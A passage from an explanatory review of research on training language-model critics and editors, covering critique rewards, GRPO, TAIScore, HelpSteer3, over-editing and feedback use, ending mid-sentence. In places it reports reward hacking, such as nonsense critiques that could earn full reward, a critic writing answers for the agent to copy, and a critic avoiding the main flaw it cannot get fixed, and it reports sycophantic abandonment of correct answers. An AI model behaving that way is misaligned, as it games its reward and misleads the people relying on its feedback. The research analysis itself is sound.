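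This reward doesn't require a critique to be true, or even readable, so a nonsense string that happened to make GPT-3 write better would earn the full reward. *RL4F* calls this risk "semantic drift". The method has no safeguard against it, but the paper reports little sign of it, perhaps because GPT-3 responds better to natural language than to gibberish.

### Tasks with checkable answers

ROUGE can give a faulty revision a high score. Rewards are better in programming and mathematics, where unit tests or an answer key can show whether the revision is right.

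*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CTRL, a method for training models to critique computer programs. The critic and the editor both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model, and only the critic was trained. Each critique contained an analysis, suggestions and a verdict on whether the program was correct. The critic received a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise.

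CTRL trains its critic without human-written critiques. Xie and colleagues ran the draft programs, showed the test results to the model, and had it write critiques. They then trained the critic to write the same critiques without seeing the results. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, this first version helped little. The editor solved 7.88% of the problems on its own and 8.36% with the critic, because the critic's advice repaired faulty programs for 3.52% of the problems but broke working ones for 3.03%. Rewarding the critic for successful revisions raised the share of solved problems to 11.76%. Repairs rose to 4.73% and breakages fell to 0.85%, so about two thirds of this further improvement came from breaking fewer working programs.

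The trained critic also helped a stronger editor, GPT-4o, which solved 20.61% of the CodeContests problems without critiques, 20.97% with its own critiques and 23.03% with CTRL's. But on another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder than with CTRL's.

When a draft is already correct, a useful critique leads the editor to leave it alone. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that rewards based only on the revision do not teach this reliably. A critic of mathematical answers that was rewarded for every correct revision became too cautious and mostly encouraged the editor to keep its answer. Another critic, which received a reward of 1 when a wrong answer became right and only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right, was too aggressive and led the editor to abandon correct answers. Each reward improved the critic's judgment of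 one kind of draft, correct or incorrect, and worsened its judgment of the other.

Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In stage I, the critic earns a reward $r_{\text{dis}}$ of 1 if its verdict on the draft matches the answer key, and the editor plays no part. In stage II, the reward becomes

$$r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1\, r_{\text{dis}}$$

where $r_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 if the revised answer is correct and $\beta_1$ sets the weight of the verdict. A KL penalty keeps the critic close to its stage I version, so that learning to give better advice does not ruin its judgement. The table shows the results on MATH, a set of competition problems, for two sizes of model. Critic and editor had the same size in each case.

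| Training of the critic | 3B: answers correct | 3B: verdicts correct | 7B: answers correct | 7B: verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.90% | – | 45.74% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.24% | 66.51% | 51.84% | 67.59% |
| CTRL's method | 46.14% | 69.29% | 53.86% | 71.42% |
| Critique-RL | 48.60% | 82.80% | 58.40% | 85.20% |

Both stages helped. The 3B editor scored 47.6% when the critic skipped stage I and 45.9% when it skipped stage II. But detecting a wrong answer is evidently not enough to correct it, since Critique-RL improved the 3B critic's verdicts by 13.5 points over CTRL's method and the final answers by only 2.5.

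Summaries can't be checked against an answer key, so Xi and colleagues used a reward model instead when they tested their method on news summaries. The unrevised summaries scored 19.69. Revisions scored 19.94 with an untrained critic and 20.81 with the trained one. The same reward model supplied the training signal and the final scores, and the paper reports no human ratings for this test. The test shows that a critic can learn to raise a reward model's score, which is a weaker result than passing unit tests.

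### Larger critics and larger editors

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* that a critique's usefulness depends on the editor using it. They call this editor the actor because it also writes the draft. They study creative writing and research reports, which have no correct answer.

One experiment tested this idea with untrained models on 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a benchmark for many kinds of writing. Some comparisons kept the draft and the editor the same and replaced the critic with a larger one, while others kept the draft and the critique the same and replaced the editor. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, rated each critique without seeing the revision. It also rated how closely each revision followed its critique. WritingBench's evaluator measured how much each revision improved on the draft. The table gives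 the changes on a 10-point scale.

| Replacement | Rating of the critique | How closely the revision follows it | Improvement over the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen critic, 8B to 32B | +0.10 to +0.17 | −0.22 to +0.01 | +0.02 to +0.09 |
| Llama critic, 8B to 70B | +0.32 to +0.33 | +0.01 to +0.04 | +0.13 to +0.15 |
| Qwen editor, 4B or 8B to 32B | same critique | +1.00 to +1.30 | +0.31 to +0.38 |
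| Llama editor, 3B or 8B to 70B | same critique | +1.09 to +1.76 | +0.32 to +0.56 |

On average, a larger critic added 0.09 points to the improvement and a larger editor added 0.39. Kim and colleagues conclude that better-rated critiques do not reliably produce better revisions. The evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest, because the larger critics were rated at most a third of a point higher, so the test shows little about what a much better critique would do. A larger editor may also write better text regardless of the critique, and the experiment did not test editors without one. The ratings for following the critique are more convincing, and they show that larger editors carried out far more of the same critique.

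Before training CTRL, Xie and colleagues ran a similar experiment on programs, with critics that could see the test results. For a 32B editor, a 7B critic made no difference, a 14B critic raised the number of solved problems by 30%, and a 32B critic raised it by 50%. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' results. But for a 7B editor, the 14B critic raised the number by 22%, while the 32B critic lowered it by 11%. These percentages seem to reflect changes of one to five solved problems, so neither pattern is reliable.

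Kim and colleagues give examples of sound critiques that a weak editor could not carry out. In one, the task was to write a martial-arts story in which calligraphy shapes the characters and the conflict. The 8B critic suggested local changes, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor a larger role, and the 8B editor made most of them. The 32B critic suggested redesigning the story so that the symbolism, the rival's motives, the climax and the ending fit together. The editor added a few symbols and a subtler exchange of dialogue, but did not connect the rival to the climax. The judge scored the 32B critique higher than the 8B critique (9.00 against 8.33), but scored the revision based on it lower for following the critique (3.50 against 8.75).

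Another task was to write a love poem of 12 to 16 lines. The larger critic suggested varied line lengths, a progression through the seasons and a quiet ending. The revision ran to 17 lines, had no such progression and ended on a cosmic declaration. A comparison of two sets of earphones failed because the critique asked for figures the editor did not have. Kim and colleagues chose these cases because the better-rated critique had led to a less faithful revision, and they warn that smaller critics are not better in general.

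### Scoring the critique together with the revision

TAIScore, short for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score, is Kim and colleagues' attempt to reward a critic only for improvements that its critique brought about. The judge model sees the prompt, the draft, the critique and the revision. It first gives four diagnostic scores from 1 to 10:

- critique quality, for whether the critique is faithful to the draft, specific, important and actionable
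- uptake, for whether the revision follows it
- targeted gain, for whether the revision is better on the point that the critique raised
- faithfulness, for whether the critique and the revision still fit the original prompt

The judge then gives a final score, also from 1 to 10, which serves as the critic's reward. The four diagnostics are meant to make the judge consider each question before choosing this score, but no formula combines them.

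An empty critique should now score poorly even if the revision is excellent, because the judge's instructions require a low score when the text improved for unrelated reasons. A sound critique that the editor could not carry out should also score poorly, because uptake and targeted gain are low. A critic trained on TAIScore therefore learns to suggest changes its editor can make. But if the editor cannot repair the weakest part of a story, the critic scores higher by mentioning something else, and a person who reads the critique will not learn about the main problem.

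The reward is only as reliable as the judge, and doubts that others have raised about judge models apply here too. To check their judge, Kim and colleagues had a second one, Claude Opus 4.8, score 800 revisions, four for each of 200 prompts. The two judges' sets of top-scoring candidates overlapped for 89.5% of the prompts, though ties make overlap more likely. In direct comparisons where neither judge gave a tie, they agreed 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using the other judge would therefore have pushed the critic in the opposite direction in more than a fifth of these comparisons.

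### Comparing four critiques of one draft

Kim and colleagues train the critic with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. Reinforcement learning depends on whether a reward is higher or lower than expected. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the average reward across a group of outputs. Xie and colleagues tried training a second network for CTRL, but switched to GRPO because the predictions were noisy and training was unstable.

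The critic writes $N$ critiques of the same draft, the editor writes one revision for each, and the judge scores them. If $r_i$ is the score for critique $c_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}$$

Take four critiques with scores of 4, 6, 6 and 8. The mean is 6, so the differences from the mean are −2, 0, 0 and 2. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{(4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4} = \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and the advantages are therefore −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. (Some programs divide by 3 instead of 4 under the root, which gives ±1.22.) Training then maximizes

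$$\frac{A_1 \log \kappa(c_1 \mid x, y_0) + \dots + A_N \log \kappa(c_N \mid x, y_0)}{N}$$

where $\kappa$ is the critic. For these four critiques, the step makes the one with a score of 8 more probable and the one with a score of 4 less probable. The two with a score of 6 do not affect it.

Scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 would give the same advantages, so the critic learns from its best attempt even when all four are bad. If all four scores are equal, it learns nothing from that draft.

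Comparing critiques within a group also solves part of the credit problem. All four critiques concern the same draft and go to the same editor, so any improvement the editor would have made without a critique raises all four scores. GRPO largely removes this shared gain when it subtracts the group's mean score. If the editor ignores the critiques, their scores differ only by chance, and over many drafts no kind of critique scores consistently higher.

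In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) derive that subtracting the average result of runs without a critique from the reward leaves the expected update unchanged, at least before the clipping that limits the size of each step. When they tried it, training improved early but later fell behind training with the simpler reward, though the test was too small to establish which reward is better.

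Rewarding only the improvement therefore does not systematically teach a critic to write empty critiques, even when the editor is strong, but the reward is noisy. With one revision for each critique, a lucky revision can make an empty critique look good, and averaging this out takes many more examples. TAIScore might reduce the noise by checking whether the critique and the improvement concern the same point.

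### Training the critic and the editor in turn

A critic adapted to one editor can become outdated when the editor improves, so Kim and colleagues train both models in turn. Both start as Qwen3-8B.

In each round, Kim and colleagues first hold the actor fixed and train the critic on 2,000 prompts with GRPO and TAIScore. The updated critic then comments on the actor's new drafts, and the actor revises them. The judge compares each revision with its draft, without seeing the critique, and they keep 2,000 pairs in which it prefers the revision. They then train the actor on these pairs with DPO, using the revision as $y_w$ and the draft as $y_l$. Because the pairs leave out the critique, the actor learns to write something closer to the revision on its first attempt. The next round starts with this new actor, and training ends after three rounds.

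The experiments compared TAIScore with two simpler rewards for the critic. For the critique-quality reward, the judge rates the soundness of the critique alone. For the outcome-gain reward, the judge rates the critique's effect, giving 1 if the revision is better than the draft, 0.5 if they are about equal and 0 if it is worse. The experiments also tested gpt-oss-120B as a critic without special training. In the table, the middle column shows the WritingBench scores of revisions by the original actor, and the last column shows those of the actor's first drafts after DPO.

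| Source of the critique | Revision by the original actor | First draft after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None, original draft | 72.33 | – |
| None, with a request to improve the draft | 73.30 | – |
| Same general critique for every draft | 73.34 | – |
| TAIScore critique of some other draft | 72.88 | – |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained as a critic | 73.82 | 75.41 |
| Critic trained on critique quality | 74.23 | 75.18 |
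| Critic trained on outcome gain | 74.44 | 75.63 |
| Critic trained on TAIScore | 75.11 | 75.96 |
| TAIScore, critic and actor trained in turn | – | 76.72 |

The middle column contains the best evidence on how much of the improvement comes from the critique. The actor gains 0.97 points by revising without a critique, and a general critique adds almost nothing to that. With critiques from the TAIScore critic it gains 2.78, so about 1.8 points come from the critique. When Kim and colleagues paired each draft with a critique written for a different one, the gain fell to 0.55, which is less than the actor gains with no critique. The actor must therefore be responding to the critique's points about the particular draft.

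By the same measure, gpt-oss-120B's critiques added about 0.5 points, although it is a much larger model. Training a small critic for its editor helped more than using a large one without that training.

After DPO, the critics' results are much closer together. The actor scored 75.41 with pairs from the untrained critic, so about 70% of the full rise from 72.33 to 76.72 required no critic training. TAIScore beat the outcome-gain reward by only 0.33. The reported standard deviations are about 0.1, but they come from sampling each trained actor three times, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. The judge's selection of better revisions may have reduced the differences between critics. A useful control would have been an actor trained on revisions written without a critique, because the judge could have selected the good ones from those too.

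TAIScore's small advantage over outcome gain may also come from its finer scale. The outcome-gain reward has only three values, so if an editor usually improves its draft, all four critiques may receive a 1 and the critic learns nothing from them. With TAIScore's ten values, the critiques are more likely to receive different scores. Testing a ten-point version of the outcome-gain reward would show whether the critic benefits from the judge seeing the critique or only from the finer scale.

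TAIScore also outperformed the simpler rewards on HelloBench, a test of long-form writing, and DeepResearch-Gym, a test of research reports. Training in turn improved every score further. Three university students compared answers to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which system had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the actor trained with TAIScore to the one trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques for 35 prompts, and the reverse for 7. They preferred training in turn to a single stage by 36 to 5. These margins are large given that the automatic scores differed by less than a point. The students did not compare TAIScore with the outcome-gain reward, the comparison that would have best tested whether the judge needs to see the critique.

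Kim and colleagues also trained critics for other actors and used them to produce pairs for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B reached 74.62 with a critic trained for Llama-3.2-3B, 75.08 with one trained for Qwen3-4B and 75.96 with its own. The critics trained for other actors still helped, but less than the untrained gpt-oss-120B, so in this test a critic outperformed the large general model only when it was trained for Qwen3-8B itself.

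### Critics of a frozen model

Polezhaev and colleagues' results suggest that critics can transfer better than this. Their method, Caddie, trains a critic to advise an agent, a model that works through a task in several steps with tools such as search. The agent itself is not trained. At a random step, the critic writes 16 pieces of advice, and the agent continues once from each. The critic is rewarded if the agent eventually succeeds and penalized for badly formatted advice. This training requires no human critiques and no judge to rate the advice.

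On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded 21.6% of the time alone and 46.9% with a trained critic of the same size. With an untrained critic of that size it reached only 23.3%, and with Kimi K3, a much larger model, as the critic it reached 29.1%. The critic trained with the small agent also raised Kimi K3's own success rate as an agent from 38.6% to 51.0%. The gains were smaller and less consistent when the agents had to search Wikipedia instead of 20 supplied passages.

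The match between critic and agent mattered here too. Polezhaev and colleagues trained the small agent itself until it reached 49.7%. The existing critic then added only 2.0 points, while a new critic trained with the improved agent added 13.9. With Wikipedia search, the older type of critic did slightly better, but the new one had trained only with supplied passages. These results mostly agree with Kim and colleagues' argument for updating the critic as the editor changes.

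Different models also benefited from different advice. In web research, the small agent tended to stop before it had enough evidence and gained most from suggestions about what to search for. A 27-billion-parameter agent tended to keep going after finding the answer and gained most from being told to stop and answer. Because the agents chose when to ask for help, the advice may not have caused the difference.

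On mathematics problems, Caddie's critic increasingly wrote solutions for the agent to copy after a few hundred training steps. The critic could try to solve these problems itself because they needed no outside information. The reward encourages this, because a correct solution that the agent always copies succeeds every time, while advice that leaves some of the work to the agent can fail. Polezhaev and colleagues point out that such a critic may improve the results without learning to give guidance that would help another model. A critic of writing could take the same shortcut by supplying finished sentences, since the prompt and the draft are often all there is to work from. TAIScore offers little protection against this, because finished sentences are specific, easy to follow and quite likely to improve the draft.

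## What makes an editor follow its feedback

An editor should make the change requested in the critique and leave the rest of the draft alone. These goals conflict, because copying the draft preserves the fault, while writing a new text may remove the fault along with much that was good.

If a critique of the iguana summary asks for the removal of "Planet Earth II", an editor can go wrong in several ways. It can copy the draft unchanged, write a whole new summary (as GPT-3.5 tended to do in Liu and colleagues' tests), or make a different change instead, such as replacing "strongly refuted" with "denied". An editor that does follow critiques can introduce errors when the critique is wrong. For example, it will remove the iguana if the critic falsely claims that the article never mentions one.

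### Feedback and edits for open-ended answers

DeFacto's editor had a source document to check against and instructions in a fixed form. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a critic and an editor for open-ended requests, which often have neither. They took prompts from two public collections of ChatGPT conversations and had various other models answer them. The prompts covered general questions, science, programming and 13 natural languages.

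More than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries commented on the answers. Each comment was 50 to 250 words long and opened by rating the answer as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. Wang and colleagues used these ratings to measure agreement between comments that otherwise had no common form. Three to five people commented on each answer, and the team kept the three comments whose ratings were closest, because outliers in the early data tended to be mistaken. If even those three ratings were far apart, such as "perfectly" and "slightly", the team dropped the answer. This left comments on 81,642 answers. The filter can also remove accurate comments, because it can't distinguish an annotator who alone notices a false claim from one who has misread the answer.

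Other annotators then edited some of the answers to follow the comments. They skipped answers that most people had found perfectly helpful, which needed no edit, and those rated not helpful, which needed a complete rewrite. They produced 14,461 edited answers. The edits changed the average length by less than 100 characters, except in programming, where answers grew by about a third. Wang and colleagues attribute this growth to added code comments and handling of unusual cases.

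Annotators sometimes skipped comments when editing. Each annotator wrote a short summary of the changes, and a Llama model checked which comments that summary addressed. The team removed the unaddressed comments from the training examples so that the editor would learn to apply all the feedback it receives. This left an average of 2.3 comments per edit. But an annotator may have skipped a comment because it was wrong, so the editor had little chance to learn when to reject one.

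### Why the editor copied its draft

Both models were trained from Llama 3.3 70B by supervised fine-tuning, the critic on the comments and the editor on the edits. The trained editor returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments described clear faults. The human editors in the training data had not done this.

Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is how supervised training measures error, though they did not test this. The loss is an average over tokens (words or pieces of words), and most tokens in a human edit come from the draft. During training, the model is given the revision up to some point and predicts the next word. For the corrected iguana summary, copying the draft gives the right prediction everywhere except where "in Planet Earth II" must be inserted. A model that mostly copies therefore has a low average loss even if it misses the correction.

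The way the editor generated its text may have made this worse. It always wrote the most probable next token. Suppose an answer has ten places where an editor might step in, and people step in at each with a probability of 20%. The chance that a person changes something is then

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

But copying is the more likely choice at each of the ten places, so even a model that had learned these probabilities exactly would copy the whole answer if it always chose the most likely option.

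To stop the copying, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on 3,274 general and science answers, each with a good edit and a bad one. The bad edits came from an early stage of the project, when some annotators changed what they themselves disliked instead of following the comments. The reward model learned to rank the good edit above both the bad edit and the unchanged answer, with equal numbers of each comparison.

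The editor then learned to raise this reward through reinforcement learning. The algorithm, REINFORCE Leave One Out, works much like the GRPO used for critics, but compares several revisions instead of several critiques. The reward depends on the whole text, so an unchanged answer scores badly even if each of its words is highly probable. After this training, the editor no longer returned unchanged answers.

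The reward model was trained on no examples of edits that followed the comments but changed too much. The good edits also averaged about 155 characters longer than the bad ones, so the reward may partly favour length. The editor's answers grew from 2,284 to 2,614 characters, but some growth was to be expected once the editor stopped copying.

### How much the feedback added

Wang and colleagues tested the pair on drafts from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct (Nemotron), using three benchmarks scored by judge models. AlpacaEval has easy prompts and corrects for answer length, MT Bench is harder, and Arena Hard is the hardest. Figures after ± are standard errors for AlpacaEval and approximate 95% margins for Arena Hard.

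| How the answer was revised | AlpacaEval | MT Bench | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 57.6 ± 1.7 | 8.98 | 85.0 ± 1.5 |
| Trained critic, trained editor | 62.8 ± 1.3 | 9.16 | 87.0 ± 1.6 |
| The same, editor without reinforcement | 64.4 ± 1.4 | 9.12 | 86.4 ± 1.5 |
| Trained critic, Nemotron as editor | 66.2 ± 1.4 | 8.94 | 85.4 ± 1.5 |
| Nemotron as critic and editor | 64.6 ± 1.2 | 9.11 | 84.6 ± 1.4 |
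| Editor trained without feedback | 67.4 ± 1.3 | 9.14 | 84.5 ± 1.4 |

On Arena Hard, the trained pair scores best and editing without feedback scores worst, but on AlpacaEval, editing without feedback scores best. Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback helps with difficult prompts but not with simple ones.

Many of these gaps are too small to rely on. With margins of 1.5 points on each score, two independent results on Arena Hard have to differ by about $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 2.1$ points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The trained pair's lead over Nemotron revising its own answers is 2.4 points, which passes. Its lead of 2.0 over the unrevised answers just misses, and so does its lead of 1.6 over the trained critic with Nemotron as editor. (All the systems answered the same prompts, which probably makes the comparisons somewhat more precise than this rule assumes.)

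The trained pair also leads the editor without feedback by 2.5 points, but only the trained pair had the reinforcement step. Without that step, the pair leads by 1.9 points on Arena Hard and trails by 3.0 on AlpacaEval, and both differences are within the margins. Every kind of revision improved the AlpacaEval score, which is the clearest result in the table. Reinforcement ended the copying but had only a small effect on the three benchmarks.

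The critic and editor helped a weaker model much more. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the drafts, revision raised its Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 74.8, far outside the margins of error. Without the same ablations for those drafts, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback.

### More drafts and more critiques

The trained critic often described an answer without naming anything to improve. Wang and colleagues estimated that only about one critique in four was useful, so they generated up to 64 for each draft to get 16 useful ones. They ranked the critiques by counting words such as "however", "lack" and "but". Using 16 useful critiques instead of two raised the Arena Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0.

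Generating more drafts also helped. Nemotron scored 88.5 when it wrote 16 answers and a reward model picked the best without any editing. The score rose to 90.2 when the critic and editor revised all 16 first. The best combination, eight drafts with 16 useful critiques each, scored 91.0. It took about as much computation as choosing among 16 unedited answers, so the 2.5-point gap between them is a fair measure of what the critic and editor contributed, and it is larger than the margins of error.

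The headline score of 92.7 came after the initial experiments, when the team found that the reward model did not always pick the best answer and replaced it with a newly released selection model. That change alone added 1.7 points, and there is no matching result for unedited answers. On 5 March 2025, the system's 92.7 was ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview (90.4) and DeepSeek R1 (92.3), although the lead over R1 is well within the margins of error.

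In a small human check, three annotators compared the scaled system's revised answer with Nemotron's own on each of 50 general prompts. They set aside six prompts where someone judged both answers invalid. Of the remaining 44, the revised answer was better for 16, worse for 7 and about the same for 21. Most of the improvements were slight, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time if the systems were equally good.

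### When the judge misses the correction

These results depend on models from 2024 and on judge models that may not recognize a correction. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested both issues with newer models. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant faults in answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to 500 difficult prompts. One type of fault swapped a name, for example, and another dropped a condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini also wrote feedback explaining how to fix each fault. An editor then revised each faulty answer twice, once with the feedback and once without.

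With Gemini 3 Flash as the editor, feedback raised the share of repaired faults from 86.3% to 95.6%. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 42.7% to 77.9% (another table in the paper gives 49.2% and 80.8%). The larger editor could find most faults without feedback, so it had less to gain.

Vaguer feedback still helped. When the feedback identified the fault but not the remedy, Gemini's repair rate was 92.8% and Qwen's was 65.9%. When it indicated only that something was wrong, the rates were 89.7% and 59.5%. Knowing where the fault was helped both editors, but Qwen, the smaller one, depended far more on being told how to fix it.

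Don-Yehiya and colleagues then used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge which of the two revisions was better. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge chose the one made without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one made with feedback 27.2% of the time, and rated the rest ties. Even in the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback had repaired the fault, the judge chose it only 54.6% of the time. Where both revisions had repaired the fault, choosing the one made without feedback could be reasonable.

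The judge could detect these faults. When it compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the planted fault, it preferred the original at least 96% of the time. When it was told what the correction should be and asked whether a revision had made it, it agreed well with human annotators. The trouble seems to come from the other changes in a revision. Editors without feedback made more stylistic changes, and the judge often gave more weight to these than to a repaired error.

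Another test used 1,000 pieces of real feedback from chatbot users. Feedback raised the share of resolved complaints from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less reliable because people and the judge agreed only weakly on whether a revision resolved the complaint.

This weakens the HelpSteer3 result that editing without feedback does best on AlpacaEval. A judge that rewards polish could produce that result even if editing with feedback removed more errors. The two experiments used different judges, whose biases may differ, but a count of corrected errors would have been better evidence.

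### Changing more than necessary

Extra changes are easier to measure in computer programs, where researchers can plant an error and know the smallest repair. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small errors into each of 400 short Python programs. About half needed only one token changed. The models received each program and a request to fix it, but no critique of the errors.

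In one program, changing a single line was enough to pass all the tests. GPT-5.4's version also passed, but it deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and other features that no test required. The typical repair from the other models that reliably solved this task inserted as few as two lines, depending on the model.

To measure this across tasks, let $C$ be the faulty program, $G$ the known repair and $M$ the model's version. If $d$ is the distance between two programs as a share of their tokens, the excess editing is

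$$e(M) = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

An excess of zero means that the model changed the code as much as the smallest repair required. The average excess over 50 combinations of model and settings was 0.195. Adding a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced it to 0.131 and raised the share of programs that passed their tests by 2.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159. Much of the over-editing was therefore default behavior that a short instruction could change. Three developers with five to ten years' experience compared pairs of working repairs and nearly always found the one with less excess easier to review.

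Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make smaller edits. After supervised training on the known repairs, 93.2% of its repairs passed for the kinds of error it had seen, but only 45.8% passed for new kinds. The model had apparently learned to reverse familiar errors rather than to limit its edits in general.

Reinforcement learning carried over much better. The reward for a repair was

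$$r(M) = \begin{cases} 0.1 - e(M) & \text{if it passes the tests} \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

A working repair with an excess above 0.3 thus earned less than a broken program. On programs with new kinds of error, the trained model repaired 78.2% and had an average excess of 0.050. When the reward covered only correctness, the model repaired 73.5% and had an average excess of 0.189. Reinforcement led the editor to change more in HelpSteer3 and less here. In both cases the reward penalized the failure the researchers wanted to remove.

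Changing how a model edits can also limit rewriting. *Reviser* (2026) describes a language model that edits a draft through cursor actions instead of writing the text out again. On CoEdIT, a collection of text-editing tasks, the larger version beat a rewriting model of the same size by 4.5 SARI points, and the smaller version beat its same-size counterpart by 7.2. SARI measures how well an edit keeps, adds and deletes the right words.

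The cursor model's lead over the rewriter came from tasks that involve making biased wording neutral, where the rewriter changed text it should have kept. But an exact copy of the draft scored 69.1 on those tasks, slightly above the larger cursor model's 68.7. The larger cursor model also left most texts nearly unchanged when asked to paraphrase them, and it was worse than the rewriter at correcting grammar. Making small edits easier reduced rewriting but brought back some of the copying.

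### Good feedback that doesn't lead to a correct answer

An editor may also fail after a critic has correctly identified the problem. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested this on questions with known answers, including competition mathematics, science and general knowledge. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, with access to the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. A filter masked the final answer in the feedback, and the model then tried again, up to ten times.

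Most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts. After ten, even the best models fell short of the accuracy they would have reached by using all the sound feedback, by 15 to 25 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, and by 3 to 8 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Better feedback helped considerably. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME when given explanations, 26.7 points more than when told only that its answer was wrong.

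Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini classify the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 still made at the end. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them, depending on the version and the task, to "feedback resistance", meaning that the model had not used clear and correct feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its classifications. The highest percentages cover very few questions, because AIME has only 30 problems and the models had already solved many of them.

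In many cases the model may have been unable to give the right answer, whereas "resistance" suggests that it could have. A student can understand that a step in a proof is wrong and still be unable to correct it. In the hardest task, multiplication under unfamiliar rules, no model exceeded 20% after ten attempts. Multiple-choice questions give stronger evidence of resistance. A model told that its answer is wrong can at least choose another option, but models often returned to the same one or two after repeated corrections.

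No simple cause explained why models failed to correct some answers after feedback. Models that were more confident in their first answers were no worse at correcting them. Answers about well-known subjects were no harder to correct than answers about obscure ones, and the length of the required reasoning made little difference. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Jiang and colleagues had some success generating 25 new answers and discarding those the model had already tried, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

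Results are much better when the feedback states what the answer should contain. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 problems in fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem came with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions for marking the answer. After each attempt, the model received the items it had failed. An answer passed only if it met every item, so a revision that damaged a correct part could make the answer fail.

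| Model | First answer | Fifth answer, no feedback | Fifth answer, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4% | 10.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |

*RefineBench* and *Feedback Friction* both tested Claude 3.7. It used nearly all the feedback in *RefineBench* but fell short of its target in *Feedback Friction*. The kind of feedback probably explains much of the difference. *RefineBench*'s checklist items often tell the model what to add, and the same items are then used to grade the revision. *Feedback Friction*'s explanations mask the answer, so the model still has to work it out. Most critiques of open-ended writing fall between the two.

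Size and general ability did not reliably predict how well a model used feedback. GPT-5 wrote some of the best first answers but made less use of feedback than o3-mini, an older and smaller model that reached 98.2%. Llama 3.1 405B scored lower than the 70B version. Among open models with at least 70 billion parameters, only DeepSeek R1 passed 90%, although Lee and colleagues describe the results for large open models as near-perfect.

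When the models received only half of the checklist items, they corrected the faults those items covered and mostly left the others. An editor of this kind therefore cannot be relied on to correct faults that its critic leaves out. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it had the whole checklist but no information about which items it had failed, so the main thing it lacked without feedback was the criteria for a good answer.

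### Giving up a correct answer

An editor that follows every critique will also follow a bad one. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ReCrit*, using multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and earth science. After a model answered, it received a comment that challenged the answer, asked the model to check it or expressed approval. The comments contained no scientific information. Xu and colleagues call a change from a right answer to a wrong one sycophancy, a term for agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth.

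Qwen3-max answered 51.16% of the biology questions correctly at first and 48.84% after the comments. It corrected some wrong answers but changed a right answer to a wrong one on 6.98% of the questions. Xu and colleagues describe this figure as a share of the initially correct answers, but in their table it is a share of all questions. The model therefore lost $6.98 / 51.16$, or about one in seven, of its initially correct answers.

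Their training method, also called ReCrit, gives each pair of answers a reward that depends on both:

| First answer | Answer after the comment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

ReCrit puts more weight on keeping a right first answer than on correcting a wrong one. The reward is 1.6 higher for keeping a right answer than for replacing it with a wrong one, and 1.1 higher for correcting a wrong answer than for failing to. Both differences would be 1 if the reward were 1 for any correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

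Take a model that has an even chance of fixing an answer if it is wrong and will certainly spoil it if it is right. Let $p$ be the probability that the first answer is right. Changing it pays off only if

$$1.1 \times 0.5 \times (1 - p) > 1.6\, p$$

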